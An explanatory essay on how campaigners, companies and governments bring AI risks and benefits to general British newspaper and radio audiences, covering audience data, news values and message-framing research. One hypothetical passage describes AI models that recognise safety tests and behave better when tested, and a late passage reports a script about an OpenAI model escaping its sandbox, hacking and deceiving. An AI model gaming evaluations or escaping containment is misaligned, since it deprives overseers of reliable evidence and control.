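# Bringing AI risks and opportunities to general newspaper and radio audiences

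## Newspapers, radio and people who do not follow technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work people would otherwise do, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. People who follow it closely have specialist websites, newsletters and podcasts. Everyone else comes across it in passing, in a radio bulletin, a phone-in about jobs or a front-page story in a paper they bought for the football. Anyone who wants this wider public to understand AI's dangers and benefits has to use newspapers, stations and programmes made for a general audience.

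Campaigning groups, governments and companies all try to reach the general public about AI. Some groups warn of severe risks. ControlAI, a non-profit organisation in London, campaigns against building superintelligence, a form of AI that would outperform people at almost everything. Its staff argue that such a system would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Governments promote skills and adoption. In June 2025, British ministers and a group of technology companies set a goal of training 7.5 million workers to use AI by 2030. Companies promote benefits. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, advertised during the 2025 Super Bowl, the most-watched American broadcast of the year, with a film that presented AI as the latest in a line of inventions starting with fire and the wheel.

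These campaigners disagree about AI, but they all have to work out how to get a story about AI into an outlet whose audience did not ask for it, and who then decides what gets printed or broadcast. Britain is the main example here because it has detailed audience figures for 2026 and a few national outlets still reach most of its population.

### Meeting the news by accident

Researchers call coming across news without looking for it "incidental exposure". Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, rewrote its main survey of news habits in 2025 to capture more of it. Ofcom now asks people about any news they came across in the past month, including "news that you just happen to see or hear", according to its *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026). By this broad measure, 96% of adults consume news, according to Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026). The new method raised the figures for every platform,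 so they are best read as a measure of how many people came across news, not how closely they paid attention.

Radio brings news to people who tuned in for something else. Radiocentre, the trade body for British commercial radio, told a House of Lords inquiry in early 2024 that people mostly choose a station for its music, with local news and information second. It cited surveys by Ofcom, the regulator. Ofcom also found that vehicles accounted for 26% of radio listening hours in early 2026, up from 21% four years before, and that just under a quarter of listeners hear radio only in the car. A driver can change the station but cannot skip a technology story in the bulletin as a newspaper reader can.

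People also come across news by accident on social media, and a good part of the news they see there comes from broadcasters. But a feed adjusts to what each person has opened before, so somebody who never opens stories about AI will probably see few of them, whereas everyone listening to the eight o'clock bulletin hears the same items.

News avoidance, the habit of deliberately limiting one's contact with the news, has grown. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveys news audiences in dozens of countries each year. In 2025 it found that 40% of people sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Their most common reason was that news lowered their mood. The institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes audiences reacting "with growing unease" to a run of political, economic and technological upheavals.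 This unease makes the job harder for campaigners who warn that AI will bring another upheaval. Those who stress AI's benefits also face a problem, because people who avoid the news miss good news too.

People who avoid news avoid it more on some media than on others, though. In a 2020 study, Radiocentre sorted commercial radio listeners into four types, called Super-seekers, Enthusiasts, Outsiders and Avoiders. Outsiders were about a third of listeners, or some 13 million people. They were the least interested in political news and the most likely to avoid news on television or social media, but the least likely to avoid it on commercial radio. They were also more likely than average to vote and to be women, less likely to be from London and the South East, and less attached to the labels of left and right.

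These people are close to an ideal audience for a campaigner because they vote, are not committed to a party and are not reached by the serious press. Some caution is needed because Radiocentre represents the stations and presented these findings to Parliament while lobbying for a law that would protect radio on smart speakers. The research is also six years old, and no independent survey in the 2026 figures uses the same four groups. The general pattern is still plausible, because a short bulletin takes much less effort for a reluctant listener than a half-hour programme or a page of newsprint.

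### How many people, and how far they trust what they hear

About 51 million people in the UK listen to the radio each week, according to RadioToday's *RAJAR Q3 2026* (2026). RAJAR, which measures radio audiences for the industry, counts anyone who listens for at least five minutes in an average week (Brooker, *RAJARs Q3 2026*, 2026). The programmes that campaigners usually think of first do not have the largest audiences.

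| Station or programme | What it offers | Weekly audience, third quarter of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (24 stations) | Pop music with short bulletins | over 13 million | RadioToday |
| BBC Radio 2 | Music and talk | 12.7 million | RadioToday |
| BBC Radio 4 | Speech | 8.7 million | RadioToday |
| Vernon Kay's show, Radio 2 | Music and talk | 6.8 million | RadioToday |
| *Today*, Radio 4 | Morning news and interviews | 5.5 million | RadioToday |
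| Talksport | Sport and phone-ins | 3.8 million | Brooker |
| LBC | News, opinion and phone-ins | 3.6 million | Brooker |

Politicians and other journalists follow *Today*, which its audience figures do not show, and ten minutes on it may be the best airtime available to a campaigner who wants to change a law. But its listeners have chosen a long news programme. Heart has more than twice as many listeners, and most of them tune in for the songs. Commercial and BBC audiences also overlap. In the second quarter of 2026, commercial stations reached 40.2 million people a week and the BBC 30.9 million, out of 51.1 million radio listeners, according to RadioToday's *Commercial radio passes 40m as BBC falls to 30.9m* (2026). At least 20 million people must therefore have listened to both.

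The share of adults in Great Britain who read a printed newspaper at least once a month fell from 41% in 2019 to 21% in 2026, according to an advertising-industry survey reproduced by Ofcom. Among people aged 75 and over, it is still 44%. Ofcom's own survey found that 33% of UK adults had seen news in a printed paper in the past month, or 44% including newspapers' websites and apps. Ofcom's print figure may be higher partly because its survey invites people to count anything they happened to see, including a paper lying on a café table. The two surveys also cover slightly different populations. British broadcasters review front pages on air, so headlines also reach people who would never buy the paper.

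More adults still get news from television than from newspapers or radio. In a month, 76% get news from television and 60% from live radio, while the BBC alone reaches 77% across all its services. Online sources have overtaken them all, at 82%. But Ofcom reports that only 2% of adults get their news solely from social media, so a general story can still reach nearly everyone some other way.

A single story can reach at most an outlet's whole audience, and it usually reaches far fewer people. After the elections of May 2026 to the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and many English councils, Ofcom asked people in those areas who knew about the elections where they had come across news of them. Of these, 15% named radio or podcasts and 13% named newspapers. In an ordinary month, 66% of UK adults hear some news in audio form and 44% see some from newspapers. The two sets of figures come from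 different questions and populations, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But the elections had weeks of coverage and a fixed date, and a single report about AI has neither. A campaigner who counts a station's whole audience as informed by one report is overestimating how many people it informed.

Trust is a second reason to use general outlets. Among people who get news from printed newspapers, 66% give them seven or more out of ten for trustworthiness. The figure is 65% for broadcast television, 51% for search engines and AI tools, and 39% for social media and video-sharing sites. Each platform is rated only by the people who use it, so newspapers' lead may partly reflect that readers who trusted them less have stopped reading them.

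These numbers differ from those in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, which put overall trust in news at 40% across the countries it covered, but the surveys ask different questions. The Reuters Institute asks whether people can trust most news most of the time, while Ofcom asks about a medium that the person has chosen to use. Someone can think poorly of "the media" and still trust their own station. Ofcom's narrower question matters more for campaigners because listeners hear an item about AI on a particular programme. However, listeners who trust a programme do not automatically trust its guests, and a familiar presenter who sounds doubtful may do a campaigner more harm than no coverage would.

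No American broadcaster reaches nearly as large a share of the population as the BBC does in Britain. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, social media and video sites passed television as a weekly source of news in the United States for the first time, by 54% to 50%. American stations also have no equivalent of due impartiality, the duty on British broadcasters to treat controversial matters fairly in a way suited to the subject. A campaigner in Britain can reach most of the country by persuading a few dozen editors and producers. To do the same in the United States, a campaigner has to work through many local stations, national networks with distinct political followings, podcasters and online personalities, and each is likely to present the message differently.

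### Earned, paid and owned media

Public relations people distinguish three ways of reaching an audience. Earned media is coverage that journalists choose to give, paid media is space or airtime that the campaigner buys, and owned media is any channel the campaigner runs, such as a website, newsletter or leaflet.

The May 2026 elections show all of them being used for one subject. Leaflets written by the parties and put through people's doors were the most common source of election information, reaching 61% of the people Ofcom asked. The BBC's main television news programmes, where journalists decided what to cover, reached 35%, and online political advertisements reached 25%. Owned media reached the most people, but parties have volunteers on every street and a reason to call. An AI campaigner's newsletter goes to people who signed up for it, who already follow the subject.

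Campaigners can avoid that problem by buying advertising, which lets them choose the wording and the day it runs. Advertisers spent £747 million on British radio in 2025 and £1,107 million on newspapers, in print and online. Buying is also becoming simpler. In June 2026 Global, which owns Heart and LBC, opened a self-service system for booking radio and poster space without going through its sales staff. However, audiences can tell that somebody paid for the message, and British law bans political advertising on television and radio.

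Campaigners have the most control over their message in an advertisement, less in an op-ed and the least in a news report. For example, a charity might want to warn people about criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. If it buys a half-page advertisement, it chooses the headline, picture and text, subject to advertising rules and the newspaper's right to refuse. If it offers an op-ed, an opinion article by an outside author, the newspaper decides whether to accept it, edits it and usually writes the headline. The argument remains the charity's own, but an editor may cut the paragraph the charity cared about most and add a more frightening headline. In a news report, the charity is one source among several. It can provide figures, a spokesman and a victim willing to talk, but the reporter may also call a bank, a telephone company and an AI firm, and conclude that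 the danger is smaller than the charity thinks.

Radio has no exact counterpart to the op-ed. The closest formats are the guest interview, in which the campaigner doesn't choose the questions, and the phone-in, in which callers can steer the discussion.

Earned coverage is the best way to reach people who were not looking for information about AI, but it is also the form of publicity campaigners control least. Editors and producers decide what becomes news, a role known as gatekeeping. Commercial radio stations take stories from local contacts, news agencies and outside suppliers such as Sky News, but Radiocentre says the stations always keep editorial control, so a charity that wants twenty seconds on Heart has to persuade a news editor to drop something else.

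## Why general newsrooms are hard to interest in AI

That editor might answer that AI already gets plenty of airtime. Be Broadcast, a British firm that helps organisations get radio and television coverage, counted more than 80,000 broadcast segments on AI in eight months, or more than 300 a day, according to Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative, finds report into UK broadcast's AI coverage*.

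Yet those segments repeatedly cover a few stock subjects, chiefly jobs and scams, and research on written news suggests that reporters seldom explain how an AI danger comes about. A newsroom can run an AI item every morning for a month and still reject nearly everything a campaigner sends, because the campaigner's story is about something else or needs two minutes of explanation to make sense.

### What broadcasters already cover

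According to Be Broadcast, broadcasters framed 52% of their AI coverage in alarmist terms, with words such as "apocalypse" and "threat", while 18% focused on opportunities such as better healthcare or higher productivity. One segment in ten ended with a clear call to action.

Jobs received the most coverage, followed by scams and deepfakes (computer-made imitations of real people), with 14% of the total. In education, 70% of coverage was mainly about ChatGPT, almost always in connection with cheating, while tutoring and help for disabled pupils came up in fewer than 5% of mentions. In the creative industries, 60% of coverage focused on threats to jobs and authenticity, and 30% on new possibilities in music, film and design.

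Be Broadcast also described a flow of stories through three tiers. National television and radio set the agenda, presenting AI as an existential risk or a flashpoint. Talk stations such as LBC and TalkTV turn those headlines into debates and phone-ins about everyday concerns. Regional radio mostly follows, and takes an interest when a scam or a local jobs story breaks. Northern Ireland, the Channel Islands and the South West of England barely featured. If this is right, a warning about existential risk on a national morning programme may have become an argument about call-centre jobs by the afternoon phone-in. The flow is hard to prove from counts, because regional stations may be reacting to the same news-agency copy as the national programmes rather than to the programmes themselves.

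The study probably covers the first eight months of 2025. Josh Wheeler, the firm's founder, spoke of mentions "this year", and a companion study of party politics, reported by the London blog Wembley Matters, covered September and October 2025. Prolific North doesn't define "alarmist" or say who or what sorted the coverage, and it uses "segments" and "mentions" interchangeably, although a passing joke about ChatGPT is a mention and not a report on AI. If the firm monitored 200 stations and channels, the daily total averages fewer than two mentions for each.

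Be Broadcast also has a commercial interest in the result. It concluded that broadcasters lack positive case studies and that brands should supply them, which is the sort of work it does for clients. The 52% is best taken as a rough sign that alarm is common on air. The list of stock subjects is more reliable, since deciding that an item is about scams takes less judgement than deciding that it is alarmist.

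In August 2026, Forbes's Serbian edition summarised a larger analysis in *Mediji sve oprezniji prema AI* ("Media ever more cautious about AI"), crediting a PR company that had examined more than 215,000 British television and radio broadcasts. Be Broadcast may also have done this analysis, but that is a guess based on its use of similar material. The analysis found British media moving away from enthusiastic reports on new products and towards AI's effects on jobs, public services, children's safety, energy use and copyright. Regulation and court cases also came up more often.

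Together, the two analyses do not show a trend. If broadcasters were already framing more than half of their coverage in alarmist terms in 2025, they had little enthusiasm left to lose. The analysts may have measured different things, since a report on a copyright trial and a presenter warning of the apocalypse could both count as negative. Of the two, the trial gives a campaigner a date, two opposing sides and a reason to ring the newsroom. The longer list of subjects is the more useful finding for campaigners of any view, because energy, schools and the courts all have their own reporters.

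### What written news covers

Older research found that coverage followed industry rather than raising alarm. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, and industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. The finding is now dated, but the pattern lasted for some years. In 2024 the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* still described coverage as led by industry sources and prone to take their claims at face value.

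*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares how outlets cover AI's risks. The researchers searched a worldwide database of online news for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 40 AI-related keywords, and downloaded 31,252 from established outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to pick out the 20,935 articles that described some effect of AI on people or society, summarise the harmful effects and sort them into the categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that merges 56 earlier lists. They checked the selection of articles against 300 they had labelled by hand, and the model scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed articles and false alarms.

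Socioeconomic and environmental harms, a category that includes lost jobs and inequality, came up most. Dangers in the way people use AI, such as relying on it too much, got much less attention. Indian and Israeli outlets gave a markedly smaller share to socioeconomic harms than outlets in the other countries did. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, such as crime and disinformation, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic harms.

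An American campaigner could therefore offer the same finding to one newspaper as a crime story and to another as a jobs story. This approach is less certain to work in Britain. Brennen and Nielsen found a similar divide there in 2018, with right-leaning outlets emphasising economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones emphasising ethics and discrimination. But a later study of British headlines, which Allaham and colleagues cite, found no strong polarisation. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from downloading more than four-fifths of the articles they had identified, so their own sample probably underrepresents subscription newspapers. It also contains no broadcasts.

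*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers on 27 countries, used six broader categories. Existential risk came fifth, ahead of only environmental risk. This seems at odds with Be Broadcast's description of national programmes that present AI as an existential risk. The word "apocalypse" may be more common in presenters' introductions than in written articles. In print and online, at least, people warning about extinction were not competing with many similar stories up to late 2024.

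The closest study of how much reporters explain comes from New Zealand. *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, Betts's master's research at Victoria University of Wellington, analysed 246 articles from 2025, drawn from the country's main newspapers and news sites, its public radio service and two Māori news outlets. Most articles mentioned both risks and benefits, but more mentioned benefits than risks, and the overall tone was more often positive than negative. An article can mention a risk and still be positive overall, so counting risks alone is a poor way to measure tone.

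Betts then graded each reference to a risk by how much it explained, and found that 71% did not explain how the risk arises. "Informatory" references (42.6%) mentioned the risk as if readers already knew what it was. "Elucidating" references (28.7%) only defined it. "Quasi-scientific" references (28.7%) explained the mechanism. For example, in an article about a program that sorts job applications, an informatory reference would mention that critics fear bias. An elucidating one would add that bias means rejecting good candidates because of their sex or race. A quasi-scientific one would explain that the program learned from the past decisions of a firm that had mostly hired men.

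Betts also found that some combinations hardly appeared. For example, articles praised AI for tailoring services to each user but rarely mentioned that a system that knows a person well can also manipulate them. Newsrooms lack this sort of story, and it would suit campaigners who like the technology as well as those who fear it. The study is small and comes from one country, and the cheerful tone it found may not carry over to Britain.

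### From pitch to headline

A newsroom can reject a story at any of several stages, starting with the pitch, which is usually an email of a few lines. *Showbiz to Spotlight*, a guide from the British PR firm Broadcast Revolution, quotes a 5 News producer who complained that "blanket emails just create noise". A producer at an Australian breakfast show made a similar point in *How to pitch a story to radio*, in the trade magazine Mediaweek, advising people to listen to the programme first, know something about the presenters, offer an exclusive if possible, and avoid naming a rival show in the email.

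Pitches by unknown experts have become harder to trust. In July 2026 the trade magazine Press Gazette reported that a service connecting journalists with sources was struggling with a flood of AI-made PR material, and that another three widely published experts appeared not to exist (Waugh 2026, *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*). A real researcher with a polished email and no history of interviews now looks a little like a fake one. Researchers can probably earn more trust by giving a university telephone number and offering to talk before the interview than by improving the email's prose.

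A journalist who likes the pitch then has to defend it to colleagues. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Radio producer* (2023) follows Samantha Lui, who works on a Canadian radio programme, through a workday. At half past nine Lui meets other producers in groups of about three, and each pitches ideas with a "treatment", a plan for turning the idea into an item. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Lui's treatment needed a Canadian customer of the bank and a reporter or technology expert who could describe the wider effects. If a campaigner sends only a report, the producer still has to find people to put on air.

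A newspaper pitch also has to reach the right desk. A study of AI in hospital waiting lists could belong to the health, technology, politics or business desk, and each can reasonably assume that another will cover it.

The editor next looks for a news peg, a recent event that gives a reason to run the story today. Slow-moving dangers have none, and when an event does come along, coverage may stick to the event. In climate reporting, for example, the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a think tank that is not neutral on the subject, found that two-thirds of British news articles about the wildfires of summer 2026 did not mention climate change (Benjamin, 2026, *Two-thirds of UK news articles about wildfires this summer haven't mentioned climate change*). A fire gives reporters flames, evacuees and a fire chief to cover, while the warming behind it has been going on for decades. AI stories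 have the same weakness. A pensioner losing her savings to a cloned voice is news, but the ease of cloning a voice gives an editor no reason to run a story today, because it was true last month and will still be true next month.

Many campaigners get the timing wrong. According to an old guide to the BBC by Roxhill Media, which sells a database of journalists to PR firms, the *Today* team met at 11.30 on the morning before each programme to discuss items and guests. A report released at nine that evening would have missed the meeting. The names in the guide are out of date and the hour may be too, but in Roxhill Media's *What do BBC producers want from PRs?*, BBC producers asked for at least a day's notice for breakfast programmes.

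Newsrooms can be easier to interest when a big story breaks. Mike Young, a former BBC presenter and producer, says in Broadcast Revolution's *Getting on the News* that producers can then find themselves in an "information vacuum", with hours to fill and few facts. A researcher who answers the phone at six in the morning after an AI failure may get more airtime than a year of press releases would bring.

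AI stories also have to fit the slots available. 5 News keeps its first fifteen minutes for the day's main stories, puts consumer items in the second half, and usually ends with a celebrity item if it has one. Campaigns nearly always appear in the second half, where AI competes with energy bills and holiday refunds. Radio slots are even tighter. A newsreader gets through about three words a second, so a twenty-second item has room for about sixty words. A three-minute breakfast interview has room for perhaps five hundred, many of them spoken by the presenter.

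The headline is written last, usually by an editor who did not write the story. The radio equivalent is the cue, which the presenter reads before the guest speaks. If the presenter asks in the cue whether robots will wipe out humanity, that becomes the subject for the next minute, whatever the guest came to discuss.

A story that a newsroom accepts can lead to another. *How A Radio Interview Can Lead To The Next Story* (Luke, 2026), a post on Be Broadcast's website, cites Dan Richards of the BBC's West Midlands station, who says that listeners' questions and comments often give a station its next item. The post advises PR teams to keep an expert available after the launch. This suits AI well, because listeners tend to ask the practical questions that the first item had no time for.

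### What editors look for

In *What is News? News values revisited (again)* (2017), the British journalism scholars Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill proposed fifteen news values, based on a study of British newspapers and the news stories that people shared most on social media. They suggested that a story generally needs at least one of these values and preferably several. Editors rarely consult such a list when they choose stories. The AI stories in this table are illustrations.

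| News value | Meaning | An AI story that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The outlet has it first | A newspaper's own test of homework chatbots |
| Bad news | Death, injury, defeat or loss | A firm replaces its call centre |
| Conflict | Arguments, strikes, splits | Actors strike over digital copies |
| Surprise | Something unexpected or unusual | A chatbot passes a medical exam |
| Audio-visuals | Strong pictures or sound | A cloned voice played on air |
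| Shareability | People are likely to pass it on | A fake photograph of the Pope |
| Entertainment | Human interest, humour, show business | A man proposes to his chatbot |
| Drama | Rescues, accidents, court cases | A family sues an AI company |
| Follow-up | Continues a story already in the news | A minister responds to the lawsuit |
| Power elite | Powerful people or organisations | A prime minister meets AI executives |
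| Relevance | Close to the audience's lives or culture | AI marking in local schools |
| Magnitude | Affects many people, or some severely | A fault that closes every airport |
| Celebrity | Famous people | A singer's voice used without consent |
| Good news | Cures, breakthroughs, wins | Software finds a missed tumour |
| Outlet's agenda | Fits the outlet's own campaign or politics | A newspaper campaigns on children's phones |

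The list partly explains the stock subjects. A story about job losses has bad news, relevance and often conflict, and a deepfake scam adds sound and sometimes a celebrity. Existential risk has greater magnitude than anything else in the table, but usually no event, picture or victim, so it tends to reach the news through a famous scientist's warning or a row between experts. When AI finds a tumour that doctors missed, the story has good news and a grateful patient, but most benefits are too small and gradual for an editor to give them a page, such as a nurse spending twenty minutes less on paperwork each shift.

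Harcup and O'Neill based their list on stories that had already been published, so it is better at explaining editors' choices than at predicting them. They also accept that luck and convenience affect which stories are chosen. A subject that an editor accepts may still not interest the audience, and researchers have to test that separately.

### Why reporters explain so little

Explaining AI takes knowledge as well as space, and general newsrooms have few full-time science or technology journalists. By the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s count, the number of American newspapers with a weekly science section had already fallen from 95 in 1989 to 19 in 2012. AI now comes up on every beat, so education, health and business reporters cover it between other stories.

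Betts interviewed eight New Zealand journalists who had reported on high-risk uses of AI. Most described AI as incidental to their usual subjects and did not report on it in any special way. They aimed to keep things simple and explained how a risk works only when the story required it. Several thought a reporter needs no deep knowledge of AI, since expert sources have it and the article only has to be accurate. But those who knew more noticed risks their sources had not raised and included them in their stories.

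What sources volunteer therefore matters a lot. The journalists valued academics, who suggested angles and sometimes whole stories. Government departments often released information only after a formal request, and companies had no duty to disclose anything. The journalists said they distrusted both, but their stories did not always reflect this. One had reported a company's figure of 92% accuracy and told Betts, "I had no reason not to believe them." Another regretted a story about a government system after learning how small the test sample was.

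An accuracy figure such as 92% can mislead even when it is true. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, and it is right 92% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. It correctly flags 92 of the sick and wrongly flags 792 of the 9,900 healthy. Of the 884 people flagged, only about one in ten is ill. A listener can follow this, but explaining it takes half a minute, and somebody in the newsroom has to know to ask how many of the people flagged are ill.

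Betts also points to a missing reference work. Climate reporters have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports set out what scientists agree on. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers only general-purpose systems, and none of the eight journalists mentioned it. Eight people are too few to represent a profession, but they had all covered serious uses of AI, and reporters who cover AI twice a year are unlikely to know the literature better. Some funders now pay for specialist AI reporters, which raises a separate argument about independence. A cheaper remedy is a two-page summary with a telephone number, written for an education correspondent with an hour to spare.

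### A safety finding at breakfast

Suppose a university team finds that several AI models can often tell a safety test from an ordinary request, and follow their safety rules more closely when they spot a test. This matters because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

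The team's press release has the title "Evaluation awareness undermines behavioural safety assurance in frontier models". A breakfast producer on a local station deletes it. It has no peg and no guest, and nobody could read the title aloud at ten past seven. A press officer tries again:

> Remember the diesel cars that passed emissions tests in the lab but polluted on the road? We've found that AI chatbots similarly behave better when they can detect that they're being tested. The city hospital starts using a chatbot for patients' questions on Thursday. The scientist who ran our tests can be in your studio from 6.30, and a member of the hospital's patient panel is happy to join her.

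This pitch has a chance because many of the station's listeners are in their cars, and in 2015 American regulators exposed Volkswagen for fitting diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test. It also has a news peg, a local angle and two guests, as Lui's treatment did.

Editors could still reject the story at the morning meeting. The team never tested the hospital's chatbot, and an honest scientist will tell the producer so. The producer may then drop the item, or run it about the hospital without the finding. The story also has no victim, and the patient panel's representative can offer only an opinion.

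Perhaps the producer passes it to the newsroom for the bulletin instead:

> University researchers say AI chatbots behave better when they can tell they're being tested. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road, and say safety checks may be missing problems. The city hospital starts using a chatbot to answer patients' questions this Thursday.

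Each sentence is true, but together they are misleading. Listeners could take the last one to mean that the researchers found a fault in the hospital's system. The size of the effect and the names of the models have been cut, and a newsreader with twenty seconds has no time to add them back.

A three-minute interview leaves more room but creates other problems. The presenter will probably start by asking whether the chatbots are lying. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas nobody programmed these models to spot a test, and the behaviour emerged from training. The Volkswagen comparison that got the scientist invited therefore misleads listeners about the cause, and correcting it takes up the first minute. The presenter then asks what people should do. "Check medical advice with a person" is sensible, but it was sensible before the study. The scientist wants developers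 to design better tests, which listeners can't arrange.

The hospital's own press officer, who wants people to know that the chatbot answers routine questions at three in the morning, has an easier pitch in some ways, because the story has a real place, a real service and perhaps a patient who likes it. But the presenter will ask how many receptionists are losing their jobs, and if the hospital has not prepared an answer, the item will become another familiar story about AI and job losses.

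Both guests can also lose their slot to breaking news. If a lorry overturns on the ring road at twenty to seven, the producer will send them home. The scientist's best hope is then to leave a mobile number so the producer can call when a chatbot goes badly wrong.

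## Choosing the subject and the tone

The scientist has to decide what to talk about and how worried to sound before the producer rings back. Four invented examples show that a message's subject and tone can vary separately, although campaigners often treat them as one decision, as if talking about jobs were moderate and talking about extinction were alarming.

| | Alarming | Calm |
|---|---|---|
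| **Jobs** | "AI is coming for your job, and nobody in government has a plan." | "Some firms now give AI the work they used to give trainees. Economists disagree about how many jobs will go." |
| **Extinction** | "If companies build machines cleverer than us, everyone you love could die." | "Some leading researchers think people could lose control of very advanced AI, with fatal results. Others doubt it." |

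An alarming message about jobs may upset a listener more than a calm one about extinction, even though losing a job is a much smaller harm. Campaigners can also discuss either subject hopefully. They could point out that governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and argue that they could agree on limits for AI too.

When a message about extinction fails, the audience may have rejected the subject or only the campaigner's tone. Researchers have compared subjects mostly in surveys about AI, while most of what they know about tone comes from experiments with health warnings.

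### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people campaigning for strong AI rules should lead with jobs and children instead of extinction, though the researchers take the risk of extinction seriously themselves. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI safeguards.

In October 2025, a study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six subjects: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. This method, called MaxDiff, forces people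 to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its worst picks from its best picks, so a message picked as best 40 times in 100 and as worst 15 times scores 25.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one wording to another. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one odd message about a chatbot therapist. Each subject had only three messages, so a single wording could change the result considerably.

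MaxDiff scores are relative, so existential risk could have come last even if all six subjects had moved people strongly. The scores also reflect people's predictions of their own behaviour, not a count of actual signatures. The list left out privacy, which might have scored higher than jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of American voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps, compared with 56% and 21% for job creation.

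Another reason to be careful about jobs is that a story about them may get a campaigner on air without making listeners want a new law. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about work but rarely connected the risk to jobs with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told people that AI able to transform the economy might arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

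In June 2025, Seismic had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

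The researchers used 15 questions about AI and society to sort respondents into 20 groups, and recommended two as especially receptive. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are well-educated office workers who use AI a lot. They are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older, richer and socially progressive. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

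World Guardians like national and local television news, so general outlets are a good way to reach them. But people in both groups follow current events closely and are unusually active in politics, and they have little in common with the reluctant commercial radio listeners whom Radiocentre called Outsiders. A message that persuades people who often sign petitions to sign another may have no effect on Outsiders.

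### From everyday harms to the gravest risks

Trippenbach and colleagues use these results in a longer argument, which has five premises:

1. Politicians act on AI when voters see it as an important problem. When voters don't, lobbyists and officials mostly decide.
2. Three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public.
3. The warnings fail for psychological reasons. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.
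4. Harms to jobs and children avoid these obstacles, because people can picture them and already worry about them.
5. Public pressure over these harms can produce general safeguards that also make a catastrophe less likely.

They conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms and deliberately steer the resulting pressure towards general safeguards.

There is good evidence that the public has not mobilised. A poll by The Argument, an American online magazine, found that a quarter of voters think AI could cause human extinction but do not rank AI as an important issue, and that only 6% of voters put it in their top two. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news reports of a teenager's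 suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

However, the warnings may have failed because few people campaigned on them. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that for years preferred private meetings with researchers, executives and officials to talking to the public. Extinction got headlines, but few local groups and little organised campaigning supported the warnings.

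The psychological explanation is also uncertain. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed it from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They argue that the danger was not remote to viewers in 1983, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities.

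If that is right, a real event might do the same for AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. Engagious, an American research firm, played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and had hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

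The August script also changed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Focus groups are also small. Still, the result supports the idea that people need something concrete, and it casts doubt on the claim that they cannot engage with catastrophe at all. An incident also gives editors a news peg.

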